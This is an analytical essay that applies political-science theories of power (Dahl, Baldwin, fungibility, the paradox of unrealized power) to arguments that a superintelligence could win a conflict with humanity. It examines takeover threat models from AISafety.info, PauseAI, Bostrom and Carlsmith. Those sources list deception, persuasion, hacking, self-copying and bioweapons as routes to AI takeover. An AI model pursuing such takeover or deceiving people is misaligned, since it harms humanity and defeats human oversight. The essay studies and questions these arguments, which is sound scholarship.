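# Power over whom, and to do what? Scope and domain in claims about superintelligence

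## What a claim about power has to specify

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intellect far more capable than any human. People who expect catastrophe from advanced AI usually argue that someone will build a superintelligence, that its aims may conflict with human ones, and that it will be powerful enough to get its way. The last step is a claim about power. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over what such a claim must specify before anyone can judge whether it is true. Many now agree that it must at least specify who has the power, over whom, and with respect to what. Writers on superintelligence often say a lot about the holder of the power but rather little about the people subject to it, or about what those people would end up doing.

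AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, written for newcomers to the subject, suggests that a weak AI might simply obey people and one at about the human level might bargain with them, but a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control, and "a superintelligence could win against us." It argues this on the ground that "intelligence confers a kind of power", where intelligence includes every trait that goes into making effective decisions. The article can't say how a superintelligence would win, just as nobody can predict a chess grandmaster's moves, but it lists things one could do: get rich on the financial markets, persuade and deceive people, break into computers, copy itself, invent weapons, combine all of these, and "do things we've never thought of at all."

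One premise of *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, by the campaign group PauseAI, is that "A takeover attempt by an ASI [artificial superintelligence] is likely to succeed". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humankind's fate would similarly depend on what the superintelligence did.

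All of this could be true, but a reader who wanted to check it would need to know who "us" is and what counts as winning. "Us" might mean every living person acting together, the governments of the nuclear powers, or the dozen engineers who could shut the system down tonight. Winning might mean that the engineers leave the system running, that armies surrender, or that everybody is dead. A system that could bring about one of these results might be unable to bring about another. AISafety.info does specify the actor. In a footnote to another version of *AI can win a conflict against us*, it sets aside cases with several powerful misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims differ from human ones), so its claim is about a single AI.

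### Superintelligence, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, similarly defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and requires an AI that "surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones".

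If superintelligence means superior cognitive performance, it remains an open question whether an AI that thinks better than generals can defeat their armies. If it includes superior military capacity, most of the answer is already in the definition. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist David Baldwin quotes the sociologist Marion Levy's warning that the more elements one puts into a definition, the more things one makes true by definition. MIRI is free to define the word as it likes, but the earlier premise, that someone will build a thing that meets the definition, then needs more support. The discussion below uses Bostrom's narrower sense because it keeps the two questions separate.

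In a *takeover*, AI systems seize control of the world against human resistance. This need not involve mass death. PauseAI says that a takeover does not have to kill everyone, but that "(almost) all humans will lose control over our future". AISafety.info says the result would probably be the loss of most of what people value, for example because everyone is dead. The definition includes resistance because people might also give up control willingly, a little at a time, and that would need a different argument.

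*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a level of technological and other advantages that is enough for "complete world domination". Whether an actor has one depends on its surroundings. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The same entry says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wiped out humanity and itself in the process would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, instead applies the term to an actor who has a more advanced AI than its opponents and uses it to disempower them. The power then belongs to whoever directs the AI.

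### Power as a relation

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), still the usual starting point, treats power as a relation between actors, not as something a person has, like money or height, as in ordinary speech. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right and they do, nobody thinks he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he directs them left when they would otherwise have gone straight. So A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway.

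Dahl's actors are individuals or groups of people, up to the size of a nation-state. He left out other animate and inanimate things because human beings were a large enough subject, but his arithmetic does not require A to be human.

Dahl remarks that the statement "the President has some power over Congress" is not empty but is not very useful. A fuller statement would include the power's *base*, *means*, *scope* and *amount*. The base is everything the President can draw on to affect what members of Congress do, including patronage, the veto, influence with voters and charm. The base has no effect on its own, and the means are the actions that put it to use, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is what Congress does in response, such as passing a bill or letting a veto stand. Dahl expresses the amount as a probability. Once the President has offered five pivotal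 senators a judgeship, for instance, a veto might have a 90 percent chance of surviving.

A single probability does not settle the amount, however, because the Senate might have let the veto stand in any case. Dahl therefore compares two. Write w for A's act and x for B's response:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl gives the example of a student named Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero and Dahl has no power over Jones in this matter, at least by asking. If Dahl then threatens to fail him in the course and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The teacher, the student and the book are the same, but Dahl is now using another base of power, his right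 to fail Jones, by means of a threat. In another example, the President appeals on national television for higher taxes. If the Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4 after such an appeal and 0.1 without one, M is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the President has power over the Senate on taxes even though the appeal will probably fail. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

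Success is therefore a poor guide to power. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin compares two nations. One raises the chance of the response it wants from 0.1 to 0.9 but is unlucky and doesn't get it. The other raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 and gets the response. Most observers would call the second nation powerful, though it changed the chance very little. Baldwin suggests that much of the apparent success of deterrence may be of this sort, since states usually try to deter others from things they were not very likely to do.

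PauseAI's premise has the same difficulty. "Likely to succeed" describes the chance that people lose control if the superintelligence makes its attempt. To judge how much power the attempt would show, we also need the chance that they would lose control without it. If people were already handing their decisions to machines and would have ended up with no say anyway, the attempt would show little power in Dahl's sense, even if it were certain to succeed.

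M does not depend on what A intends, so even people who doubt that machines have intentions can apply it to them. It is less clear whether the definition behind M requires intention. Steven Lukes, a critic of Dahl, reads the definition as covering accidental influence. Baldwin replies that to "get" someone to do something, in plain English, implies a purpose. The dispute would matter for an AI that changed how people live without aiming to, but it matters less for takeover, where the claim is about an attempt.

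Dahl adds two conditions: A's act must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between A and B. He illustrates the first with a corporation whose top officials fall into line whenever the president announces a policy. If the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand, there is reason to reconsider who runs the firm. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined because the condition serves a practical purpose, which is to let the inquiry stop where no connection exists. An AI on an isolated computer that nobody consults has no power over anyone, however intelligent it is. AISafety.info meets this condition in at least one place, where it says that the superintelligence could bring down civilization with engineered bioweapons "if it has lab access", whether through robots or through people it has hired or persuaded.

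The time condition needs a qualification, because people often give way before anyone has asked them to, foreseeing what will happen if they don't. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, and according to Baldwin it led to the one major change Dahl made to his definition. From 1976 on, Dahl looked for the cause of B's behaviour in A's preferences, which made it easier for the definition to cover such cases. If a government submitted to a superintelligence that had not yet made any demand, that would be a case of power in this revised sense.

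Comparing power is harder than the formula suggests. Dahl can get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave for New York. The New Haven police can prevent about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks we can't say whether he or the police have more power unless we are ready to treat the two relations as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

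We can rank two actors by their power over the same people on the same issue, but the ranking may change with the issue. Dahl, March and Nasatir ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. William Fulbright ranked high on foreign policy and low on taxes, Harry Byrd ranked the reverse, and only three of the 34 were in the top group on both. The ranking is rough because it relied only on roll-call votes, so a senator who guessed which side would win and joined it would have looked influential. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would have more power than a government likewise has to specify on which issues and over which people.

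### Scope and domain

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin urged this way of thinking on students of international relations. He argued that if power is a kind of causation, one has to make clear "who is influencing whom with respect to what", and so "both scope and domain must be specified or implied". By domain he means the actors over whom someone has power. Part of the argument for this rule is grammatical. Baldwin's later survey, *Power and International Relations*, borrows it from the political scientist Jack Nagel, who argues that "X has power" may sound sensible, but "X causes" is nonsense, because a cause has to be the cause of something.

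Baldwin reported in 1971 that Dahl, like Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan before him, regarded statements about power that leave out the scope as "virtually meaningless". Dahl's own remark about the President and Congress in 1957 was milder, and the milder verdict seems right. "The President has power over Congress" rules out a Congress that always ignores the President completely, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether next week's tax bill will pass.

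Baldwin's main concern is the practical problem of estimating power without knowing over whom it would be used and for what. He observed in 1979 that it is easier to judge whether an architect has enough materials after learning whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. His later survey gives a diplomatic example, in which estimating Guatemala's potential power requires knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. Without that knowledge, an analyst can only count resources, and large resources do not always bring power.

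Harold and Margaret Sprout, two scholars of international relations, used the term *policy-contingency framework* for the setting that an estimate of this sort presupposes. The framework states who is trying, or might try, to get whom to do what. The Sprouts also wanted it to specify the time, place and means of the attempt, though Baldwin treats their requirement as roughly equivalent to Dahl's. The framework can be broad. The Sprouts conceded that estimates for every country in every imaginable contingency would run to millions of combinations, and proposed to study only those likely to matter. Nagel likewise allows an outcome to cover many diverse cases. A general claim about superintelligence can therefore meet the standard, for example by specifying every government on earth as its domain and who commands each government's armed forces as its scope.

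Writers use the word *domain* in different senses. Dahl's 1957 list of the parts of a power statement includes its "source, domain, or base", so for him the domain was what an actor such as the President could draw on. He called the people influenced respondents. Later political scientists use *domain* for those people. Baldwin's survey, in which B is the actor being influenced, explains domain as how big B is or how many Bs there are, and notes that Russia's domain is smaller today than the Soviet Union's was. AI writers, including Bostrom, use the word for a field of competence such as hacking or biology.

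Mixing these senses of "domain" invites a bad inference. "It outperforms humans in every domain" can seem to mean "it has power in every domain", which can in turn seem to mean "it has power over everyone". Below, *domain* always means the set of targets, *scope* means the issue or behaviour on which an actor influences them, and *field* means an area of competence. *Power resource* means what Dahl calls a base.

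"Specified or implied" is a lenient standard. "The policeman can stop the traffic" meets it because readers understand "the traffic" to mean whatever reaches that crossing while the policeman is on duty. A short sentence about superintelligence may be just as acceptable, provided that the context supplies the rest and attentive readers would all fill it in the same way. The AISafety.info claim can be compared with Dahl's two examples.

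| | Teacher and student | President and Senate | Superintelligence and "us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Dahl | the President | one misaligned AI |
| Domain | Jones | the Senate | "us" |
| Scope | reading a book over the holidays | voting for higher taxes | giving up control of the world, perhaps dying |
| Base | the right to fail Jones | influence with the voters | intelligence, in a wide sense |
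| Means | a threat | a television appeal | trade, persuasion, hacking, self-copying, new weapons, others unknown |
| Amount | 0.98 | 0.3 | "could" |

AISafety.info gives most of its detail on base and means. Dahl thought both were worth studying, but he held that comparisons of actors' power should focus on responses, and that bases and means matter only so far as we can infer responses from them. The context gives some help with the responses. AISafety.info compares the conflict to one in which all the world's chimpanzees unite against humanity and lose, which suggests that "us" means the whole human race on one side. Yet its bioweapon route relies on people whom the AI has employed or persuaded, so some of "us" are working for the other side. Careful readers could therefore disagree about which people the superintelligence has to defeat and which it only has to hire or persuade.

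## Why large resources do not always bring power

An actor with far more money, weapons and skill than anyone else does not necessarily have more power over every target and for every purpose, so these distinctions matter even when the advantage is large. Many people have assumed otherwise about states. Their reasoning fails first because it is unclear what "more" power means, and political scientists have learned where it fails mostly from wars, embargoes and alliances.

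### Adding power up

Dahl could not rank his own power against that of the New Haven police. Suppose that forty students park near his office and the police stop about half of them from overstaying. The police then control about twenty people, while Dahl can get only ten to an examination, but he has a larger effect on the probability that each one complies. To rank the two, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the number of people, the change in probability, and the difference between an examination and a parked car.

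Comparing power by the change in probability is straightforward when everything else is equal. In another of Dahl's examples, there is a 0.6 chance that at least two thirds of the Democratic senators will support the President's proposals on federal aid to education, and Dahl can do nothing to change that. If Senator Johnson, the majority leader, puts his full support and skill behind the proposals, the chance might rise to 0.8. Johnson therefore has more power than Dahl over these senators on this issue.

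Comparing the sizes of two scopes is harder. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl gets two responses and his neighbour gets one, but few people would say that this alone makes Dahl's scope larger. We can rank two scopes without judgement only when A can get every response that B can get and at least one more. Counting the people influenced is no easier, because someone who can swing 49 undergraduates for or against federal aid to education has less power than someone who can swing 49 senators.

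The same problem arises when two actors have influence on two issues. Suppose X can raise the chance of getting its way by 0.9 on trade and by 0.1 on arms control, while Y can raise it by 0.4 on each. If the issues count equally, X is ahead:

X: (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

Y: (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4

If arms control counts three times as much as trade, Y is ahead:

X: (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.3

Y: (0.4 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.4

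X leads whenever trade gets more than three eighths of the weight. Neither actor's influence over anyone changed between the two calculations.

Dahl thought comparisons of power could still be useful. Choosing what to treat as comparable is arbitrary, he wrote, only in the way that putting any two plants or two atoms in the same class is arbitrary, and the choice is justified by its usefulness. Comparing a British prime minister's power over taxes with an American president's power over foreign policy would seem far-fetched, because it is hard to see what anyone would learn from it. Comparing their power over taxes might be worthwhile.

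A study of power can mislead if it does not separate one issue from another. Dahl criticised a well-known study of a large Southern city on these grounds. The researcher had asked local leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a project before the community. The answers seemed to show that a few top leaders made the key decisions and a larger group carried them out. But the question did not distinguish between taxes, schools and attracting new industry, so the answers were consistent either with the same few people running everything or with different people running different areas.

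Anyone who ranks a superintelligence above every government in overall power has also decided how much weight to give each issue, usually without saying so. Someone who worries mainly about extinction might reasonably put all the weight on whether the AI could kill everyone. This makes the comparison easier but limits it to a single issue, and it leaves open whether the AI could get a parliament to pass a law.

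### A formula for national power

Governments have wanted a single number all the same. Ray Cline, who had held senior intelligence posts at the CIA and the State Department, offered one in *World Power Assessment* (1975). As Baldwin reports it, the formula is

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

where P is a country's perceived power, C its "critical mass" of population and territory, E its economic capability, M its military capability, S its strategic purpose and W its will to pursue a national strategy. Cline scored forty countries. The United States got 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5, or nearly twice as much.

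Cline defined power much as Dahl did, but his totals don't show which government could make which other government do what. For example, nobody could tell from the figure of 67.5 whether the Soviet Union could get Japan to give up a fishing ground. Baldwin also complains that Cline hardly considers whether a resource that works on one government might be useless or even counterproductive on another.

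The equation rests on some strong assumptions that are easy to miss. Because it adds C, E and M, a country can make up for a weak army with a large population, and at the same rate in every dispute. It then multiplies the sum by S + W, so judgements about strategy scale the whole total. Cline gave American strategy 0.3 and Soviet strategy 0.8. If both countries had scored 0.5 for will and had identical populations, economies and armies, their multipliers would have been 0.8 and 1.3, and the Soviet total would have been over 60 per cent higher.

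Baldwin points out that Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for aggrandizement and low marks to those without. Near the end of his book, Cline described the strategy he wanted for the United States and admitted that the earlier pages had assumed it. So he did have a policy-contingency framework, but he presented it only after the scores. The Sprouts would have put the framework first, because in their view figures for territory and population have political meaning only once the analyst has assumed who will attempt what, and against whom.

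### The paradox of unrealized power

Predictions of power based on resources often go wrong. In a passage that Baldwin quotes, the historian Arthur Schlesinger wrote that President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow kept calling the United States "the greatest power in the world", and that Johnson could not conceive that it was unable to dispose of "a collection of night-riders in black pajamas" in Vietnam. People also asked how the Arab states could get away with defying the United States, and how tiny Israel could have so much influence on American foreign policy. Baldwin called this puzzle the *paradox of unrealized power*.

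When the side with larger resources loses, one explanation is that it lacked the skill, unity or will to use them. On this view, the Arabs did not know how to use their tanks, and the Americans did not dare to use their bombs. Baldwin prefers the explanation that whoever predicted a win wrongly assumed that resources useful in one setting would be equally useful in another. In his view, the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He gives the example of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. The United States had aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which may be good for deterring a nuclear attack, but there was too little time to replace them with conventional bombs, so the aircraft may have been no use for a rescue.

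Baldwin has two reasons for his preference. The first is that if skill and will count as explanations, an analyst who has badly misjudged a country's resources can always blame its failures on unskilled or weak-willed leaders. Baldwin imagines an analyst who counts a country's two-headed goats, smog and asses' jawbones as strengths, is baffled when it loses World War III, and decides that its leaders must have lacked commitment. Baldwin thinks people made a less absurd version of this mistake when they counted American soldiers and nuclear weapons and then blamed the defeat in Vietnam on weak leadership. If leaders are likely to be unskilled or half-hearted, the estimate of the country's power should allow for that beforehand.

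Baldwin's other reason is that focusing on skill keeps the analyst looking at A when the explanation may lie with B. Suppose A threatens to beat B, and B does not give way. An analyst looking for poor execution will ask whether A made the threat convincingly. But if B is a masochist, even a convincing threat would have failed. Baldwin would count skill as one more resource and ask, as with any other, what it can achieve against this target.

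The political scientist Klaus Knorr distinguished putative power, which a nation can possess and accumulate, from actualized power. In his account, the target's perceptions and values matter only when putative power is converted into actualized power. Baldwin replies that they matter earlier, because if the target's values make a threat useless, the threatener never had any putative power over that target in this respect.

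*Power analysis* (Guzzini 2010) uses an example from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz to show that having a gun does not always bring power. A sentry points his gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder stops, he may be a soldier who obeys any sentry's order, in which case the gun made no difference. If he walks on and the sentry shoots him, he may have cared more about getting in than about staying alive. He may even have wanted to die and got the sentry to kill him.

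Guzzini also agrees that explanations by failed conversion are logically flawed, because no outcome could show them to be wrong. If the side judged strong loses, it is still counted as strong and is said to have failed to use its strength. But he observes that Baldwin's approach is also peculiar, because it treats a resource that does not work as never having been a power resource in that setting. Power therefore never fails, and the fault is always the analyst's.

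An analyst can explain any defeat afterwards by saying that the loser's resources were unsuited to the contest or that the loser used them badly. Either explanation is worth something only if the analyst said beforehand what the resources were good for, and against whom.

How to interpret the Vietnam War is still disputed. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kitchen (2026) observes that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even though it failed to get what it wanted. Kitchen regards power as a capacity to prevail with some probability, so a failure does not disprove it. This fits Dahl's measure, under which a powerful actor can be unlucky. But years of failure at the same task are harder to attribute to bad luck. The United States could have had great power over North Vietnam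 in some matters, such as what the North could safely leave undefended, but little in the matter that decided the war.

Arguments about AI can have the same gap. A *conversion assumption* is an unstated premise that some resource or ability will yield influence over a given target on a given issue. For example, "It could make billions on the stock market, so it could control the government" depends on the premise that wealth would give an AI control of the government. That may be true of some governments and some decisions, but the ability to make billions is not enough to show it.

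### Why political resources are not like money

A resource is *fungible* to the extent that its holder can use it on many issues and targets without much loss. Money is the standard example. Baldwin notes that the owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory. A country that can deter nuclear attack has no comparable way to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World.

Money makes such exchanges easy because it is both a means of payment and a common measure of value. Guzzini credits the French scholar Raymond Aron with seeing why this matters for theory. Economists can put a person's competing wants on one scale because money has already given them prices. Politics has no such prices, so a theorist who assumes that states maximize power, as firms maximize profit, has no unit for the total.

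Even money has limits. Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), distinguishes money from purchasing power, which is a relation in which A gets B to sell him something. Most people can ignore scope and domain when they shop, but a French vending machine is outside the domain of an American quarter, and atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship are outside the scope of money. Money is also not always necessary, since an honest face or an acquaintance with the seller may do almost as well. Baldwin concludes that "moneyness" is a matter of degree. A resource has more of it the more reliably it works and the more issues and people it works on.

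Political resources differ in the same way. Baldwin expects most people to rank money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises fairly high, and hula hoops fairly low. Intelligence might also rank near the top, unless it is better understood as skill in using the other resources. But Baldwin insists that no other political resource comes close to money.

A resource can also harm its owner. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose, and a country's nuclear weapons make it harder to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Baldwin also draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to show that weapons suited to a first strike can weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expects to be struck first has a reason to attack sooner. In his later survey, Baldwin adds that the same stockpile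 may deter one country and start an arms race with another.

Baldwin argues that arming for the worst war may leave a country less prepared for other situations, even though a family that saves money for the worst emergency is also prepared for smaller ones. A country that stores food against a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid. One that becomes self-sufficient may lose bargaining power in trade talks, presumably because it has less to offer and less to withhold. An AI that had shown it could deceive anyone might similarly be unable to get anyone to believe its promises.

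### The case for fungibility

Many scholars think that Baldwin goes too far, especially about force. Robert Gilpin called force the ultimate form of power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were otherwise sceptical of the traditional emphasis on armies, but they wrote that the state with superior military force will prevail if there are no limits on the means states can use. Baldwin answers that this is a hypothesis. He says it does not obviously fit 1973, when he thinks the Arab oil embargo may have worked better than the American threat of force. Most states settle most disputes without using or threatening force.

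Robert Art made the best-known case for the other side. *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (Art, 1996) is about how useful military power is outside military affairs. According to Baldwin, Art and the theorist Kenneth Waltz hold that power resources become more fungible as their amount increases, so power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones.

Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and his survey summarizes the objection. More resources certainly allow a state to influence more actors on more issues, but fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount. Rich people can buy more things than poor people because they have more dollars, not because each dollar is more fungible. Baldwin concludes that the claim that having more resources makes them more fungible rests either on a confusion about the word or on a logic that nobody has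 yet spelled out.

Art (1999) answered in the same issue of the journal, in *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. Guzzini, who cites the debate, reports Art as insisting that even if nobody can measure capabilities cleanly, it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes get a rough sense of one another's capabilities. This seems right, since diplomats could hardly do their work otherwise. Guzzini replies that such a rough sense depends on a shared convention about what counts, which holds only as long as the leaders accept it. Governments have had a long time to form conventions about one another but have had no dealings with a superintelligence, so Art's observation is less helpful there.

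Baldwin is right about the rich person's dollar, but something close to Art's claim is still true. A large enough stock of a resource can make up for poor fungibility, provided that every unit helps a little. Suppose that a unit of some resource brings one unit of influence on the issue it suits and a twentieth of that on another issue. An actor with 200 units still gets ten units of influence on the other issue, twice as much as a rival with five units of the resource that suits it. But if every unit does a little harm, a larger stock does more harm, and no number of warheads will win the mayoral election in New Haven. For an actor with enormous resources, whether they help at all may therefore matter more than how well they convert.

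Such an actor may also be able to exchange the resources it has for those it lacks. A rich country can build a strong army, and an AI with money could hire people whose skills or contacts it needed. This is a good reason not to judge an actor only by what it holds today, but somebody still has to respond to the army or the hired people in the way the actor wants.

Drezner's *Military Primacy Doesn’t Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013) examined three ways in which military primacy might bring a country economic gains. Investors might prefer to put their capital in the safest place, other governments might grant the strongest state favours, or its strength might support an international order from which it profits. Drezner found little evidence that military primacy attracts private capital. The evidence for favours from governments was better for periods with two great powers than for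 periods with one. The evidence was strongest for gains from such an international order, but military predominance played only a supporting part in producing them.

Others disagree. The Rising Powers Initiative describes a response to Drezner that finds clear economic benefits in primacy, including foreign investment, the global reserve currency and bargaining leverage. The argument continued in *Correspondence* (Maass, Norrlof and Drezner, 2014). Even on Drezner's reading, military power has some use outside military affairs. His findings count against the assumption that it must be very useful there, and his result for favours suggests that its usefulness depends on how many rival powers a government can turn to.

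### How analysts now assess national power

Kitchen's paper shows how far specialists have accepted these criticisms and how often governments still ignore them. Scholars of international relations have long used totals such as the Composite Index of National Capability to explain how great powers balance against one another over time. Kitchen thinks even this use has had mixed success, and calls it a category mistake to use such totals to forecast whether a state can impose its will.

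Part of the problem is the data. Military spending measures what a country puts in, so cost overruns, corruption and veterans' pensions can all raise it without adding any capability. In 2014 Nigeria revised the basis of its statistics, and its reported GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight. Kitchen remarks that no serious scholar would say Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but several of the formulas would imply it. A bad measure can also become a goal. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Defense Department judged its performance by enemy body counts and kill ratios.

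The larger problem is that different kinds of resources have no common unit and are mostly hard to convert into one another, which better data would not solve. Kitchen compares a capability to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. It can make someone drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and the effect depends on the drinker and the company. He therefore recommends assessing power issue by issue. He calls the issue the "domain" and the actors affected the "scope", noting that this reverses Baldwin's usage. Adding up resources within one issue may be reasonable, and works best in economics, finance and technology, where most components have a price. Even within military affairs, an analyst cannot sensibly add ships to satellites without some view of the fighting they are for.

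For each issue, Kitchen wants a causal account before the analyst asks whether good data exist. The analyst should be able to explain how well an indicator measures the resource, and how likely the resource is to produce an effect, under what conditions and at what cost. The account should also cover what kind of advantage matters. In some contests the leader takes nearly everything, while in others the outcome depends on the size of the gap or simply on the ranking.

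An advantage gives an actor power only if it changes what somebody does. The United States has used its central place in the world's payment systems to impose harsh secondary sanctions. Those sanctions have prompted calls for alternative payment systems and reserve currencies, so using the advantage may weaken it. Kitchen believes that decision-makers often misjudge what they can do with their position more than they misjudge the position itself, because they underestimate their opponents' will and capacity to innovate.

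Kitchen's remedy is simulation, which includes war games, exercises in which one team plays the adversary, and stress tests. Participants play particular actors and find out which resources each is prepared to use, when, and what it would lose by using them. He thinks running several rounds is especially useful, since a powerful actor with little commitment may win the first and then lose interest, while a weaker one that cares more keeps coming back. Simulations give less definite answers than a ranking does. The organisers also cannot include "humanity" as a player until they have decided which people and governments that means and what each of them wants.

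## What "powerful" means in arguments about AI risk

The word "powerful" has at least four meanings in arguments about AI risk. They differ in how fully they specify whom an AI would influence and what it would get them to do.

| Meaning | An AI is powerful in this sense if | Scope | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General success | it achieves its goals, whatever they are, in many fields | whatever its goals require of people | anyone whose help it needs or who could stop it |
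| Influential skills | it beats the best humans at tasks that bring people power today | unspecified, varies with the task | unspecified, varies with the task |
| All-purpose means | it holds things, such as money, that help with many goals | unspecified | unspecified, possibly nobody |
| Overwhelming strength | it could defeat humanity even if humanity resisted | losing control of the world | all of humanity |

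An AI could be powerful in one of these senses and weak in another. A trading program with ten billion dollars has all-purpose means, but it could not defeat an army. If it can only buy and sell shares, it could not even hire a lawyer.

### General success

A common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of fields. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving this definition to someone who asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

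If intelligence means success at achieving goals, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition, but it doesn't help predict what a new AI could do. If a company's system solved every problem in mathematics, the company would still have to show that the system could achieve its goals when dealing with customers, courts and governments before it could call the system intelligent in this sense. But that ability is what the argument was supposed to establish.

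*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) avoids the problem. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he explicitly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Whether intelligence brings power is then a question of fact.

Patel thinks intelligence and power are only weakly connected among individuals. He says that "the physicists are not running the world" and that, if intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. He suspects that extreme power may correlate more with height than with this kind of intelligence. In his view, games like Diplomacy and Go mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real-world power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people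 to work with you. His example is Trump, who he says is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training AI systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding does much to produce them.

His remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it looks, because most physicists have never tried to run the world and few people get the chance. Some of Patel's readers asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a lot, even if charisma and willingness to take risks matter too. Others pointed out that people differ fairly little in intelligence, so comparisons between them may be a poor guide to much larger gaps, such as the one between humans and lions.

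A larger gap in intelligence might not guarantee power either. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom observes that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to us as we do to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

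Patel believes intelligence helps groups much more than individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with success among nations, because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and doubts a single AI will outthink everyone.

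A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Patel's essay objects that a single AI could itself be such a group. Its owners could run thousands of nearly identical copies, which could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and pursue the same goals. This is a good answer to the claim that power requires many cooperating minds, but a weaker one to the point about authority, because agreement among the copies does not oblige anyone else to obey them.

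Both sides expect AI to have a lot of influence, but they disagree about who would have it. Patel is thinking of many firms, while his critic is thinking of one coordinated population of AIs. They may also be thinking of influence over different targets. For example, a firm that can take customers from its rivals doesn't necessarily have power over the government that taxes it.

### Influential skills

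Carlsmith argues in six steps that AI systems might permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at over 10 per cent a year later. His first step requires AI systems with *advanced capability*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

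Advanced capability is a lower bar than superintelligence. Carlsmith wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he deliberately included some that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so he does not treat advanced capability as proof that an AI could take over. He considers whether its power-seeking would go far enough to disempower humanity separately, in the fifth of his argument's six steps.

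To say that a task "grants" power is to assume that skill at the task turns into power. Military strategy gives generals power because officers carry out their plans. A prisoner who made equally good plans would have no power over the enemy unless someone outside used them. Persuasion requires an audience, and research usually requires a laboratory and people willing to build what the researcher has designed. These tasks bring power to people who already have a certain position among other people. An AI might lack that position, or it might have a better one, since a single system can talk to millions of people at once.

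The real-world power that a given performance yields also depends on the surroundings, and Carlsmith admits that it "can shift dramatically" as society and technology change. A scribe has a lot of influence in a village where nobody else can read, but loses most of it when the village gets a school. Similarly, an AI that would be the best hacker today might be an ordinary one by the time someone builds it, if defenders have similar systems by then.

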